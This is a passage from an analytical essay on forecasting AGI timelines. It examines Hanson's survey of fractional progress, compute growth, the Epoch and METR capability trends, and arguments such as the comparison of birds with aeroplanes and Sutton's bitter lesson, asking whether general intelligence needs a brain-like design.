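| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | 180 | Slower |
| Big data analysis | David Kelley, 2015 | 5% | 380 | Faster |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 180 | Faster |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | 380 | Faster |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 | Not given |

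Two experts also said that computers had already reached or passed human level twenty years earlier in constraint satisfaction (for example, drawing up a timetable that obeys many rules) and had improved since.

The table in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists four experts who noticed acceleration, all in responses from 2014 or later, though the page's summary mentions only one. Kelley, Kautz and Legault dated the acceleration to the two to five years before they responded, when deep neural networks were spreading through the field.

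Hanson asked about each field as people had understood it twenty years earlier. Otherwise, someone could define a field in hindsight by the problems researchers had solved, and so overstate its progress.

When the share is small, though, a slight change in it greatly changes the forecast. An expert who says 6% instead of 5% shortens the forecast by 67 years, and one who says 2% instead of 1% shortens it by a thousand. Nobody can judge the distance to human-level analogy that precisely, because there is no agreed unit for measuring it.

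Covering a small share of the distance can also make a large practical difference. Peter Norvig, then at Google, told Hanson that he agreed with Cardie, and that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable over the same twenty years. If so, AI became useful for language tasks with about four-fifths of the distance still to go.

### From 372 years to 32

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) extrapolates from these answers and compares the results with the group's 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. It assumes that each field keeps its average pace and that human-level AI arrives when the median field reaches human level. The second assumption is generous, since half the fields would still be below human level then.

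| Whose answers | People | Median years left, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | About 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| At least 20 years in their field | 8 | 142 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| Answered about machine learning as a whole | 69 | 32 |
| Answered about a narrower field | 70 | 44 |

The figure of 372 matches Mitchell's answer, since 380 years from 2012 is 372 years from 2020. The last two groups add up to more than 107 people, so either some people are in both or one of the counts is wrong.

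Part of the difference between 372 and 36 comes from who answered. The 2016 survey included only machine-learning researchers, so it had nobody from analogical reasoning or knowledge representation. Experience seems to matter more. Hanson asked only people with at least twenty years in a field. When AI Impacts applied the same rule to its own survey, it got 142 years, though from only eight people.

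Experience can have such a large effect even if researchers agree about how their field has progressed. Suppose two researchers in 2016 both say that their field has covered 12% of the distance since they joined it, one twenty years ago and the other four. At the same rate, covering the rest would take about 143 years from 2020 by the first answer and about 25 by the second, close to the medians for the most and least experienced groups. If nearly all the progress came in the last four years, both researchers saw it, but the first researcher's average also includes sixteen years in which little happened.

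In that case, the newcomer's pace is the better guide for as long as it lasts. Reports of acceleration support this reading. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said their field was speeding up, compared with four of the nine people who answered Hanson on this point. AI Impacts also raises the other possibility, that newcomers overestimate the importance of recent advances.

Hanson prefers the second explanation. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said that people new to the field see a program like AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, and conclude that machines will soon do everything. People who have spent decades on AI, he said, can list the simplifications that made the problem manageable. He also distrusts the dates researchers give when asked directly, because their answers are inconsistent. They expect it to take about twice as long for most people to lose their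 jobs as for computers to do almost everything, even though employers would have good reason to switch to cheaper machines.

Hanson expects the pace to stay steady because innovation mostly comes in small pieces. The best locomotives, for example, have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800. If human-level AI instead depended on one breakthrough that could come at any time, with an average wait of 200 years, the chance of it arriving next year would be 1 in 200. Steady progress makes an arrival that early far less likely, because too much work remains. But Hanson's forecast also assumes that progress is linear, and smooth progress can still speed up or slow down.

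### Growth in computing power

Suppose someone invests one dollar at 10% a year and waits for it to grow to ten billion. After 217 years the account holds about one billion, a tenth of the target. It reaches ten billion 24 years later, whereas a straight-line forecast based on the first 217 years would have predicted a further wait of almost 2,000 years.

Critics of Hanson's method think AI could progress in much the same way, because the computing power behind it grows exponentially. The price of computation fell about tenfold every 7.7 years, so the amount of computation a dollar could buy rose roughly 400-fold over the two decades Hanson's experts were describing. If their fields covered 5% of the distance with the help of that increase, then projecting another 5% over the next twenty years assumes another increase of the same size.

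Over 372 years, those increases multiply what a dollar buys by about $10^{48}$. If the world economy also grew by 3.5% a year, there would be at least $10^5$ times as much money to spend, and so about $10^{53}$ times as much computing power. Training GPT-3 took roughly $10^{23}$ FLOP, or arithmetic operations, so the largest training run of the 2390s would use $10^{76}$. All the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth could not power that much ordinary computation. Evolution produced human intelligence with vastly less computation, so the critics conclude that the time remaining can't be estimated by extending the experts' percentages in a straight line. The last 90% of the distance should take much less than nine times as long as the first 10%.

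Evolution is another comparison, because most of its visible progress, judged by human abilities, came at the very end. The ancestors that humans share with chimpanzees lived only several million years ago, after more than 99% of the history of life. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's. Yet few people would say that an AI with the mind of a chimpanzee had covered 99%, or even 90%, of the distance to human level.

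A defender of Hanson can reply that computing power may not be the bottleneck. Even with unlimited computing power, researchers might not know how to build AGI, and progress would then depend on how fast they have good ideas. Hanson can't rely on this reply entirely, because he has suggested elsewhere that better hardware lets researchers test more ideas. The reply also fits some abilities better than others. Models improved greatly at mathematics between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but they still don't retain new information even though developers have used far more computing power over the years, so that ability may well require a new idea.

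The total is too absurd for the 372-year estimate to be credible, but that doesn't prove AGI is near. The same method gives about $10^{43}$ FLOP for the 142-year estimate, which is enormous but harder to rule out. The shortest estimates also have a weakness, because they are based on years when spending on the largest models grew much faster than the economy. That can't continue for decades, and progress may slow when it stops.

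### How the estimates have held up

Hanson's list is useful because he chose the fields before anyone knew how they would turn out. At the pace Cardie reported in 2013, language processing would be about a third of the way to human level by 2026. Kautz's answer puts it at 15%. But GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing on the AGI Score in 2025. Although language models still make up facts and so haven't matched people in every respect, even a third of the way is clearly too low.

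At Mitchell's pace, analogical reasoning would reach 8.5% by 2026. Reasoning by analogy means noticing that two different situations have the same structure. ARC's coloured-grid puzzles test a narrow form of it, and Claude Opus 5's 90% on ARC-AGI-2 is hard to reconcile with such slow progress. But the grids are much simpler than most analogies people use. A lawyer, for example, may have to recognise that a dispute about a lost parcel raises the same question as an old case about a runaway horse.

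Robotic grasping looks different. Dollar's figure implies less than 2% by 2026. Meta's V-JEPA 2 can guide a robot arm in unfamiliar laboratories, which is progress, but a person can find the right key in a coat pocket without looking or peel an orange. Dollar's estimate may have been too low, but on this evidence it wasn't obviously wrong.

Progress in describing videos is harder to assess. The demonstration that most impressed Hanson in 2012 was a system called Video In Sentences Out, which wrote short descriptions of simple videos. Human judges decided that 601 of its 2,247 sentences, or 26.7%, were true. Only 7.9% were about something worth mentioning in the video. Several current models can describe ordinary videos in fluent paragraphs, so the field has plainly advanced. To measure how far, judges would have to rate a current model's sentences on the same videos. The best models' near-chance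 results on physical plausibility in 2025 also suggest that fluency can hide a lack of understanding.

Language and analogy probably pulled ahead together because the same kind of model improved both. The extrapolation treats progress in each field as independent, which was reasonable when researchers in each field built their own programs. In 2019 Hanson still told AI Impacts that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. LLMs are strong evidence that progress doesn't have to come one tool at a time, although robotic grasping shows that one general method has not improved everything equally.

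### Hanson's more recent views

Hanson, in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, gives a median date of about 2150 for human-level AI. He is "pretty sure" that it won't come within thirty years and offers to bet on it. His answer is undated, but he discusses GPT-3 and the early image generator DALL-E as news, so it probably predates most of the progress described above. In 1983, impressive demonstrations persuaded him to leave graduate school to work in AI, because he thought human-level machines must be close. He says similar demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950, and that people are bad at judging how much remains to be done.

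He also proposes a better test than demonstrations, which is how much the world pays for work done by AI compared with work done by people. He says AI's share has long been very low and has risen very slowly. The share is still very low. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, which is less than 0.1% of the world economy. But the share is no longer rising very slowly. Anthropic did not exist before 2021, and Wiblin puts the explosion in AI revenue first in his review of the evidence from 2026.

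Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes a world run by emulations, which are computer copies of individual human brains. In an interview about ten years later, Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he still saw a substantial chance that the first human-level AI would be an emulation, but he had come to fear, "and maybe even expect", that this future would take longer to arrive than he had hoped.

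His reason has little to do with AI. He thinks that humanity has replaced hundreds of thousands of small cultures with a few very large ones, so harmful changes in values no longer get weeded out, and that civilisation will therefore peak and decline. A decline could delay AGI by interrupting research, but that possibility is not evidence about how much research remains.

### Epoch's index and METR's time horizons

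Repeated measurements avoid the need to ask people for their impressions. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many benchmarks in its Capabilities Index. It has to combine them because a test that was hard for GPT-4 is often too easy for a model from 2026, while a test that is hard now would have given GPT-4 almost nothing. In simplified form, the index treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as

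$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ controls how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Benchmarks that both older and newer models have taken connect the two ends of the scale.

Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 (March 2023) a score of 125.8. GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150, and Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives that model 167. The leading score rose by about ten points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and by about sixteen a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

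METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures time horizons instead. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds on half its attempts. If a model succeeds at 90% of ten-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 10% of all-day tasks, its time horizon is one hour. The hour is how long the task takes a person, and the model may finish in two minutes or fail immediately.

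METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reports at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is about eight doublings in three years, or one every four to five months.

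METR can't currently follow the trend much further. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, it needs enough tasks that are long enough for the model to fail, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. METR therefore can't tell from these tasks whether the trend has since continued, slowed or sped up.

Even people who follow these measurements closely have been surprised. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a METR employee writes that forecasts made in January 2026 for the whole year already seemed much too conservative a month later, at least for software engineering. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts time horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026, but only for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. An AI can run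 its code to see whether it works, and try again if it doesn't. It can't check a business strategy that way, and Wiblin's review of 2026 lists AI's continuing struggle to run a business alongside METR's graph.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares a wider range of forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take between six and eighteen. Todd says his own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow, although critics at the time accused him of believing company hype. Eighteen months is a short period for judging forecasts, but these results are some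 evidence against Hanson's view that outsiders and newcomers get carried away by demonstrations.

Sceptics are right that a trend can end, but this one did not end with GPT-5, since Epoch's index has risen by 17 points since that model's release. Gary Marcus had cited GPT-5, which he called "just okay", and Meta's disappointing Llama 4 as signs that the link between computing power and performance was breaking down. In the October 2025 lecture that R&D World reported, he compared that link to Moore's Law, the long-running growth in the number of components on a chip, which he said had run out.

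### Why these trends don't measure brain-likeness

Both Epoch and METR measure whether a model gets the right answer or finishes the job. This is likeness of ability, as described earlier, and only for the abilities their tests cover. A model can score higher by training on more data, using more computing power or checking its work more carefully, without learning or processing information more as a brain does. Among the vision models that researchers have compared with monkey brains, scores for predicting neural activity levelled off while task performance kept improving.

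The numbers above are compatible with the claim that AI has made little progress towards working the way the brain does. But they also show that AI's abilities are growing quickly, so slow progress in brain-likeness can't be used as evidence that those abilities are growing slowly.

Epoch's index can't be turned into a fractional estimate either, because nobody has marked human level on it. The rise from 125.8 to 167 could be most of the distance to human level or a small part of it. METR's horizons do involve people, but only to time the tasks. A new employee's second month of work draws on what happened in the first, and a collection of separate tasks doesn't test that, however long the tasks are.

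The AGI Score does have an end point, so a line through the results for GPT-4 and GPT-5 can be extended to 100%, but the date depends on which figures from the test are used. The overall score rose from 27% to 57% in the 29 months between the two models' releases, and at that pace a model would reach 100% early in 2029. With Fourati's stricter figures of 7% and 24%, the line reaches 100% in 2036. For long-term memory storage alone, both models scored zero, so the line never rises.

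### "70 to 80% there"

When asked in spring 2026 how close AI was to AGI, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, said he was "basically 70 to 80% there." According to R&D World, he expected AGI within a couple of years. His percentage is an estimate of fractional progress like the ones Hanson collected, and it has the same faults.

Brockman did not say where the distance begins. If we count from OpenAI's founding at the end of 2015, the first 75% took a little over ten years, and the rest would take between three and four at the same pace. If we count from the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, the first 75% took seventy years, and the rest would take 23. Both estimates assume a straight line, which may be wrong here too, and this time the error could go either way. Progress might keep accelerating, or the last quarter might contain the problems researchers left until last because they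 were hardest. Brockman says current models still struggle with some very basic tasks.

Brockman also has an obvious interest in a high number, since his company depends on investors who believe that AGI is close. Hanson's experts had less money at stake, though they may have kept habits from a time when nothing in AI worked very well. By Todd's count, company leaders have recently been more accurate than most forecasters, so Brockman's interest justifies discounting his estimate but not ignoring it.

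Hanson and Brockman were also measuring progress toward different goals. Hanson's list includes robotic grasping, while Brockman described an AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer, and he expected its abilities to remain uneven. In one of his examples, an engineer gave a model a design document and got back a working program that the model had tested and improved by itself. An AI could do nearly all office work this well and still be unable to clear a table or remember what it had learned on the job a month earlier.

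## Deciding whether general intelligence needs a brain-like design

AI systems are quickly scoring higher on tests, although they still don't learn or process information much as a brain does. Premise 2 of the argument from slow progress is that general intelligence requires a brain-like design, which implies that AI can't reach AGI without becoming more brain-like. Nobody has built an AGI, so nobody can test the premise directly. AI's progress so far provides indirect evidence, as does the history of flight, where engineers also tried to match something that animals could already do.

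### Advances that owed little to the brain

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching. A search program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own next moves, and so on. It scores the positions at the end of each line and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side means considering up to $35^6$, or about 1.8 billion, positions. No person could play like this. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) recalls that the result dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had been trying to give programs a human understanding of the game and complained that people didn't play chess that way.

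Language models also moved away from a brain-inspired design. About ten years ago, researchers expected to handle speech and text with recurrent neural networks, which the brain had partly inspired. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and feeds its own earlier activity back in, which gives it a running memory of the sentence. These networks are hard to train on long texts because the error signal has to travel back through every step. A signal that shrinks by a tenth at each step falls to about 0.003% of its original size after 100 steps, while one that grows by a tenth at each step becomes almost 14,000 times larger.

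The transformer, introduced in 2017, avoids this problem by dropping recurrence. It takes in the whole text at once, with each word tagged by position, so the first word can affect the hundredth directly. The Transmitter points out that its attention operation has little to do with what psychologists call attention, which depends on a person's expectations and intentions. The operation also multiplies one set of activations by another, which would be awkward to do with neurons. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Middlebrooks (2024) that transformers are "almost a counter-example to the successes of NeuroAI", the field that combines neuroscience and AI. Zador works in that field and thinks biology still has a lot to teach AI, so he had no reason to exaggerate.

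Partly because transformers use so much energy, some researchers have returned to designs that resemble recurrent networks. But The Transmitter notes that these designs, such as Mamba, often use operations that don't correspond to anything in real neural circuits.

Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them on many problems whose answers a computer can check, using reinforcement learning to make the kinds of steps that led to right answers more likely. By 2026, models trained this way could do many software tasks that take a skilled person a whole day, and one had produced a mathematical breakthrough. Developers didn't need neuroscience to think of writing out steps, since anyone who has done long division on paper knows that it helps.

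AI can therefore advance a long way without becoming more like the brain in structure or processing. That doesn't prove it can reach AGI that way, since chess programs improved for decades without gaining any other ability.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton thinks these cases follow a pattern. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and eventually someone overtakes them with a general method that uses far more computing power. He thinks two methods, search and learning, can use almost unlimited computing power. He says researchers keep making the mistake because computing power changes little during a single project, though it grows enormously over a slightly longer period.

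Go followed the same pattern as chess about twenty years later. In speech recognition, the US defence research agency DARPA held a competition in the 1970s in which some teams programmed in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Statistical methods that used less of this knowledge and more computation did better, and neural networks later relied even less on built-in knowledge and more on computation. In computer vision, researchers once programmed systems to look for edges and cylinders, whereas modern networks learn what to look for.

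Sutton's essay slightly simplifies the history. For example, grandmasters helped IBM's engineers build chess knowledge into Deep Blue. But the general pattern is hard to dispute, and it is evidence against the view that hand-written rules will overtake learning.

Sutton's bitter lesson leaves open whether the best learning method is the brain's, though people sometimes also take it as an argument against imitating the brain. Sutton objects to programming in what people think they know about space, objects or other minds. He wants AI "that can discover like we can", and a learning method copied from the brain could be just as general as any other.

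### What AI has borrowed from brains and animals

The artificial neuron is the largest idea AI has borrowed from the brain. Engineers kept the principle that a network stores information in the strengths of its connections, and dropped nearly everything else about the cells. But a design inspired by the brain may not resemble it. John von Neumann's 1945 report on the design of the modern digital computer cited only one work, McCulloch and Pitts's paper on neurons, but that does not make ordinary software such as a spreadsheet brain-like.

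Convolutional networks are based on a more specific finding about the brain. Hubel and Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that respond to the same feature, such as a vertical edge, in different parts of the visual field. A convolutional network copies this by sliding a small filter over the whole picture. Connecting every point of a 100-by-100 picture to every unit in a layer of the same size would take 100 million weights, but a three-by-three filter needs only nine. Once the network has learned to detect an edge, it can detect it anywhere in the picture. A brain can't share weights exactly in this way, because each neuron has its own synapses, so engineers added that part themselves.

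Convolution, which engineers borrowed from the brain, is one of the few built-in ideas that Sutton says modern vision systems have kept. Vision transformers mostly do without it, but they need more training images to compensate. Engineers with enough data could therefore manage without this brain-like design.

Reinforcement learning came from animal behaviour rather than brain tissue. Psychologists had long known that animals repeat actions that bring rewards, and that they learn most when a reward surprises them. Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto helped turn this into mathematics. In one common version, the program estimates the value $V$ of each situation, meaning how much reward it expects from there on, and corrects the estimate using the error

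$$\delta = r + \gamma V_{\text{next}} - V_{\text{now}}$$

where $r$ is the reward it has just received and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a program values its position in a game at 5 and makes a move that brings no immediate reward but leads to a position it values at 8. With $\gamma = 1$ the error is 3, so the program raises its estimate of the first position. In the 1990s neuroscientists found that some of the brain's dopamine neurons behave much as though they were signalling this error.

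The match is impressive, but it didn't make programs learn as quickly as animals. AlphaStar used reinforcement learning and still needed far more practice than any human player. Either the brain does something else that matters more, or animals start with much better knowledge of their situation.

It is doubtful that some other AI techniques came from neuroscience. Dropout switches off random units during training so that a network doesn't depend on any one of them. The Transmitter links it to the way real synapses sometimes fail to pass on a signal. Its inventors also compared it to sexual reproduction, which breaks up combinations of genes, so synapses may not have inspired it.

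AI has taken some important principles from brains and animals, but few of the details. A sceptic can reasonably expect that a principle AI still lacks will also come from studying brains and animals.

### Birds and aeroplanes

The usual argument that general intelligence doesn't need a brain-like design is that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. *When Planes Fly Better than Birds* (Banerjee, 2025) gives a recent version. Fixed-wing aeroplanes often outperform birds, and programs for Go and protein structure outperform people by methods no person uses.

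Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, developed the comparison much further in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), which imagines an argument in the late 1800s. An optimist says that birds fly by pushing a winged body through the air, so a machine with wings will fly once engines are strong and light enough. A pessimist replies that the machines can't flap, have no feathers to control small eddies, and can't regrow damaged parts, and that nobody even understands how a buzzard soars without moving its wings. The pessimist was right about all of these differences, but the Wright brothers still flew in 1903.

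Kokotajlo thinks that people who list the differences between brains and neural networks are making the same mistake. Even if a simple network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long as a person learns, were enough for general intelligence, human brains would still have evolved to be small, intricate and efficient. A brain ten times as large would use ten times the energy, hamper movement and make birth much more difficult. A childhood ten times as long would leave more time for predators or accidents to kill the child. Natural selection therefore favours instincts and specialised circuits that reduce the brain size and learning time people need. It can also produce elaborate designs with almost no extra resources, because it already acts on millions of individuals over millions of generations. And some of the brain's complexity may exist to make us want food, safety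 and children rather than to make us clever.

This is a good argument, but it only removes a reason for pessimism. If the brain would look complicated whether or not a simpler design could do the same job, its complexity isn't evidence either way. We would still need some other reason to think a large, simple network is enough.

Kokotajlo looks to the history of engines. He guessed that the key to flight was power-to-weight ratio, and hired an assistant to collect figures for old engines. Engines had been improving for decades, and powered flight arrived at about the time their ratio matched that of bird muscle. He concludes that engine progress determined the decade in which powered flight arrived, while insight and experiment determined who flew first. He also thinks extra power makes the design problem easier. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine wouldn't have worked with any engine, but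 with an engine a hundred times as powerful for its weight, an inventor could have succeeded with a very crude design.

Kokotajlo acknowledges that his figures are rough. Many engines are missing, the bird muscle comes from one species, and much of the steam data includes the weight of the whole locomotive. Power also wasn't enough by itself, even for good engineers. Samuel Langley's Aerodrome had a much more powerful engine for its weight than the Wrights' machine did, but it crashed into the Potomac River nine days before they flew. This is consistent with Kokotajlo's claim, which is only that engines determined the decade in which powered flight arrived.

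For AI, Kokotajlo thinks the variables that matter most might be network size and training time. His optimist expects human-level AI within a few years of building networks that are as large as a brain and train for as long as a human lifetime. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1*, a 2025 essay by the researcher Steven Byrnes, estimates that a human lifetime of thinking takes roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, which is about as many as GPT-3's training took in 2020. But the brain has 100 trillion connections, far more than the weights in any model whose size is public. Kokotajlo deliberately left "size" and "training time" undefined, so nobody can tell whether the optimist's forecast has failed or isn't due yet.

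### A two-part test

Kokotajlo accepts that a missing property can count against near-term AI, but only if AI needs the property and researchers won't find it soon after models are large enough and trained enough.

Someone in 1895 could have plausibly argued that flying machines were far off because they used so much more energy than birds, or because nobody knew how to steer one. Aeroplanes turned out not to need a bird's efficiency, since they could burn more fuel. They did need steering, but the Wrights worked it out within a few years.

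Kokotajlo applies the test to transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world, rather than to AGI. He points out that a very good research tool could be transformative even if it were worse than people at many things. AI could therefore be transformative without having every property that AGI needs.

#### Sample efficiency

Kokotajlo's main example is sample efficiency. People learn from much less data than AI does, and this matters a great deal to them, but that doesn't show that general intelligence requires it. Similarly, a bird that used as much energy as an aeroplane would soon die, but aeroplanes can fly without a bird's energy efficiency.

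He then builds a better argument, partly from the work of Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster. Transformative AI would have to run companies, lead armies or design new chips, and there is little data on how to do these jobs well. A slow learner would make serious mistakes, and by the time it had enough experience, the world would have changed. Researchers have been looking for a solution for decades, so one is unlikely to come soon. Larger networks learn more from each example, but if the trend continues, they will still learn less from each example than people do even after growing several hundred or a thousand times larger. An automated search for a better design might need almost as many trials as evolution did.

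Kokotajlo called this a good argument but wasn't convinced, because he hadn't checked its claims and suspected some were false. Both halves of the argument look weaker five years later.

The first half is weaker if a finished model can learn a new job quickly, even if its original training was inefficient. GPT-6 Astra has learned unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than people needed. But a game shows the effect of a move immediately, while a chief executive may wait years to find out whether buying a rival was a mistake. If skill at learning games doesn't carry over to jobs like that, those jobs could still require sample efficiency.

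The best models could barely play those games about six months before Astra's success. Training on similar games may have helped, but at least for short tasks on a screen, progress that fast is hard to reconcile with the second half of the argument, which expects several more decades of work. The argument has held up better for physical skills such as grasping, where progress has been slower.

#### Continual learning

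Continual learning is more likely to be necessary for AGI, since almost every adult gets better at a job by doing it. However, programmers already find AI very useful without it.

Some people doubt that AGI needs continual learning inside a single model. A company could let a million copies of a model work for a month, then use the best results to train the next version. Human knowledge grows somewhat like this, since each generation teaches the next what it has found out. But it can be hard to tell which results are best. Programs and chemicals can be tested, but if nothing outside the model checks its conclusions, the next version will learn its mistakes and repeat them with more confidence. The method also suits general skills better than knowledge about one person. A carer has to learn how a particular man likes his breakfast, for example, and retraining a model for each person would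 be an awkward way to learn such details.

It is harder still to judge whether researchers will find a solution soon, because the AGI Score's results for memory storage give no trend to extend. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) suggests estimating the wait from the gaps between earlier breakthroughs. It uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that says the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. If the last breakthrough came $a$ years ago, the chance of another within $t$ years is

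$$P = \frac{t}{a + t}$$

The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally important idea in the next three years is 3/(9 + 3), or 25%. Modern deep learning (training networks with many layers) dates from about 2010 in the essay's list, so the chance of an idea as important as that reaches 25% after a little over five years. According to the essay, companies already have the computing power to scale up a new idea quickly, which they didn't have in 2017.

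This is a useful reminder that a needed breakthrough may not be decades away. But the next important idea might make models cheaper or better at handling video without solving continual learning. The formula also gives a 75% chance that the wait for an idea like the transformer will be longer than three years, and a 50% chance that it will be longer than nine.

Continual learning therefore passes the first part of the test fairly well if the forecast is about AGI. The second part requires guessing how long research will take, and sceptics have no better way to do that than anyone else.

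### Perching in a tree

In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test* (2018), the roboticist Rodney Brooks answers the aeroplane argument, which he had heard many times. He accepts that a human-level AI may not need to work much like a person, but points out that aeroplanes still can't do everything birds do. We can't fly up from the ground and perch in a tall tree, or take off and land wherever we like without a large and very noisy machine.

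Aeroplanes can't perch as birds do, but they succeeded because people wanted to travel quickly and didn't mind needing a runway. AGI, by definition, has to match people across the range of cognitive tasks, so an AI with a comparable gap in its abilities wouldn't qualify. The aeroplane comparison is therefore good support for the forecast that AI can become far more useful without resembling a brain, but weaker support for the forecast that it can match us at everything.

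Brooks also notes that the Wrights did study birds. Wilbur Wright observed that birds twist the tips of their wings to roll left or right. Otto Lilienthal, whose gliding inspired the brothers, published a book on bird flight as the basis of aviation and made more than 2,000 flights in his own gliders before a crash killed him in 1896. More recently, studies of flying animals have influenced the upturned winglets on airliners. The Wrights learned from birds how to control a turn, but they didn't copy the feathers or the flapping. AI has borrowed from the brain in much the same way. It may still be missing something as important as the way birds turn, which is a reason to doubt that engineers can ignore the brain.

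Brooks thinks AI is missing at least a hundred things it needs for general intelligence, and he illustrates them with two jobs for a future AGI. One is a robot that looks after an old man at home for ten or twenty years. It has to tell a used tissue from a dropped sock, follow his speech as he starts to forget words, lift him safely, and decide whether to keep a secret from his children. The other is a program that plans a hospital's dialysis ward as though nobody had ever built one, and has to account for details such as the boredom of people in the waiting room. Since 2018 AI has come much closer to doing the planning job than the caring job. Models can discuss waiting rooms and fire regulations at length, but a person would still need to check any ward they designed. No robot is close to helping a frail man out of bed in an ordinary house and adapting to him as he declines. One kind of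 model has narrowed many of Brooks's hundred gaps together, which shows that they weren't all independent, but many remain.

### Flying to the Moon

A couple of years later, in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, Brooks used flight to argue for a much longer wait. He compares deep learning to the engine that made aeroplanes possible, and expects it to transform the economy and everyday life as they did. But he likens reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. No improved aeroplane could get there, because wings need air. The journey takes rockets, which work on different principles. We also don't know how strong the equivalent of gravity is for AI. If the Earth were twice as wide and equally dense, gravity at its surface would be twice as strong, and chemical rockets might not reach orbit. Two hundred years ago nobody could have worked out whether such rockets would ever reach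 the Moon, and Brooks thinks we know as little about human-level AI today.

He admits that he held the belief first and then looked for an analogy to fit it. The analogy explains his view clearly, but it isn't evidence that human-level intelligence is like the Moon, which aeroplanes can't reach, rather than the other side of the Atlantic, which better aeroplanes did reach. A reader points out in a comment under the essay that there is nothing useful between the Earth and the Moon, but there are many useful abilities between today's AI and a human mind, and researchers can learn from each one. Even if Brooks is right that AI needs its own equivalent of rockets, people had crude rockets for centuries before they had aeroplanes, so the method that leads to AGI may already exist in a form that doesn't impress anyone.

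Both writers also rely on a single technology, flight. Kokotajlo calls it weak evidence and would like someone to study other cases in which engineers tried to match something in nature. Those cases would probably support different conclusions. Factories use great heat and pressure to turn nitrogen from the air into fertiliser, while bacteria do the same chemistry at soil temperature, so brute force worked there too. But engineers have had powerful motors for more than a century and still can't build a robot hand as skilful as a person's.

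Banerjee adds that the laws of flight are well understood, whereas intelligence depends on goals, values and context. The contrast was less sharp in 1903, when much about flight was not yet understood. But the Wrights could see whether their machine flew, while researchers still disagree about whether a given machine is generally intelligent.

### Researchers who expect AGI to need the brain's methods

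Some researchers accept a version of premise 2. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that LLMs will never become AGI, however much developers enlarge or adjust them. Byrnes thinks the brain has a fairly simple core of intelligence that LLMs lack. His evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers, and he describes it as more or less a single learning method that starts with random connections. The instructions for building it fit into a small genome, yet the same design has let people learn to farm, do science and build rockets. Nobody knows how it works, so a powerful way of learning remains to be discovered.

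Byrnes argues that LLMs get their power mainly from imitating human writing, so they run into trouble where human knowledge stops. He points to deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language and created one, whereas an LLM trained on no grammatical language would never start producing it. A commenter on the essay cites a 2017 experiment in which AI agents in a shared simulated world developed signals with meanings people could interpret. Those agents were small networks that learned by acting together, not LLMs that learned from text, so the result fits Byrnes's view that the learning method matters.

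Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind neuroscientist who now runs the research organisation Convergent Research, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that AI researchers have neglected loss functions, the formulas that define what a network is trained to do (*Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, 2025). LLMs start with one simple loss function, which scores how well they predict the next token. Marblestone suspects that evolution gave the brain many, for different regions and different stages of childhood, so that a child has something like a built-in curriculum.

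He explains the idea with a theory of Byrnes's. Older parts of the brain make us flinch when something small and dark runs towards us. Another part learns to predict the flinch a moment in advance. Its input includes everything the cortex has learned, so it soon responds to a room where spiders live and even to the word "spider". A crude reflex can thus become attached to ideas that evolution could not have built into the brain. If something similar teaches children whom to trust and what to be curious about, it could partly explain why they learn so much from so little.

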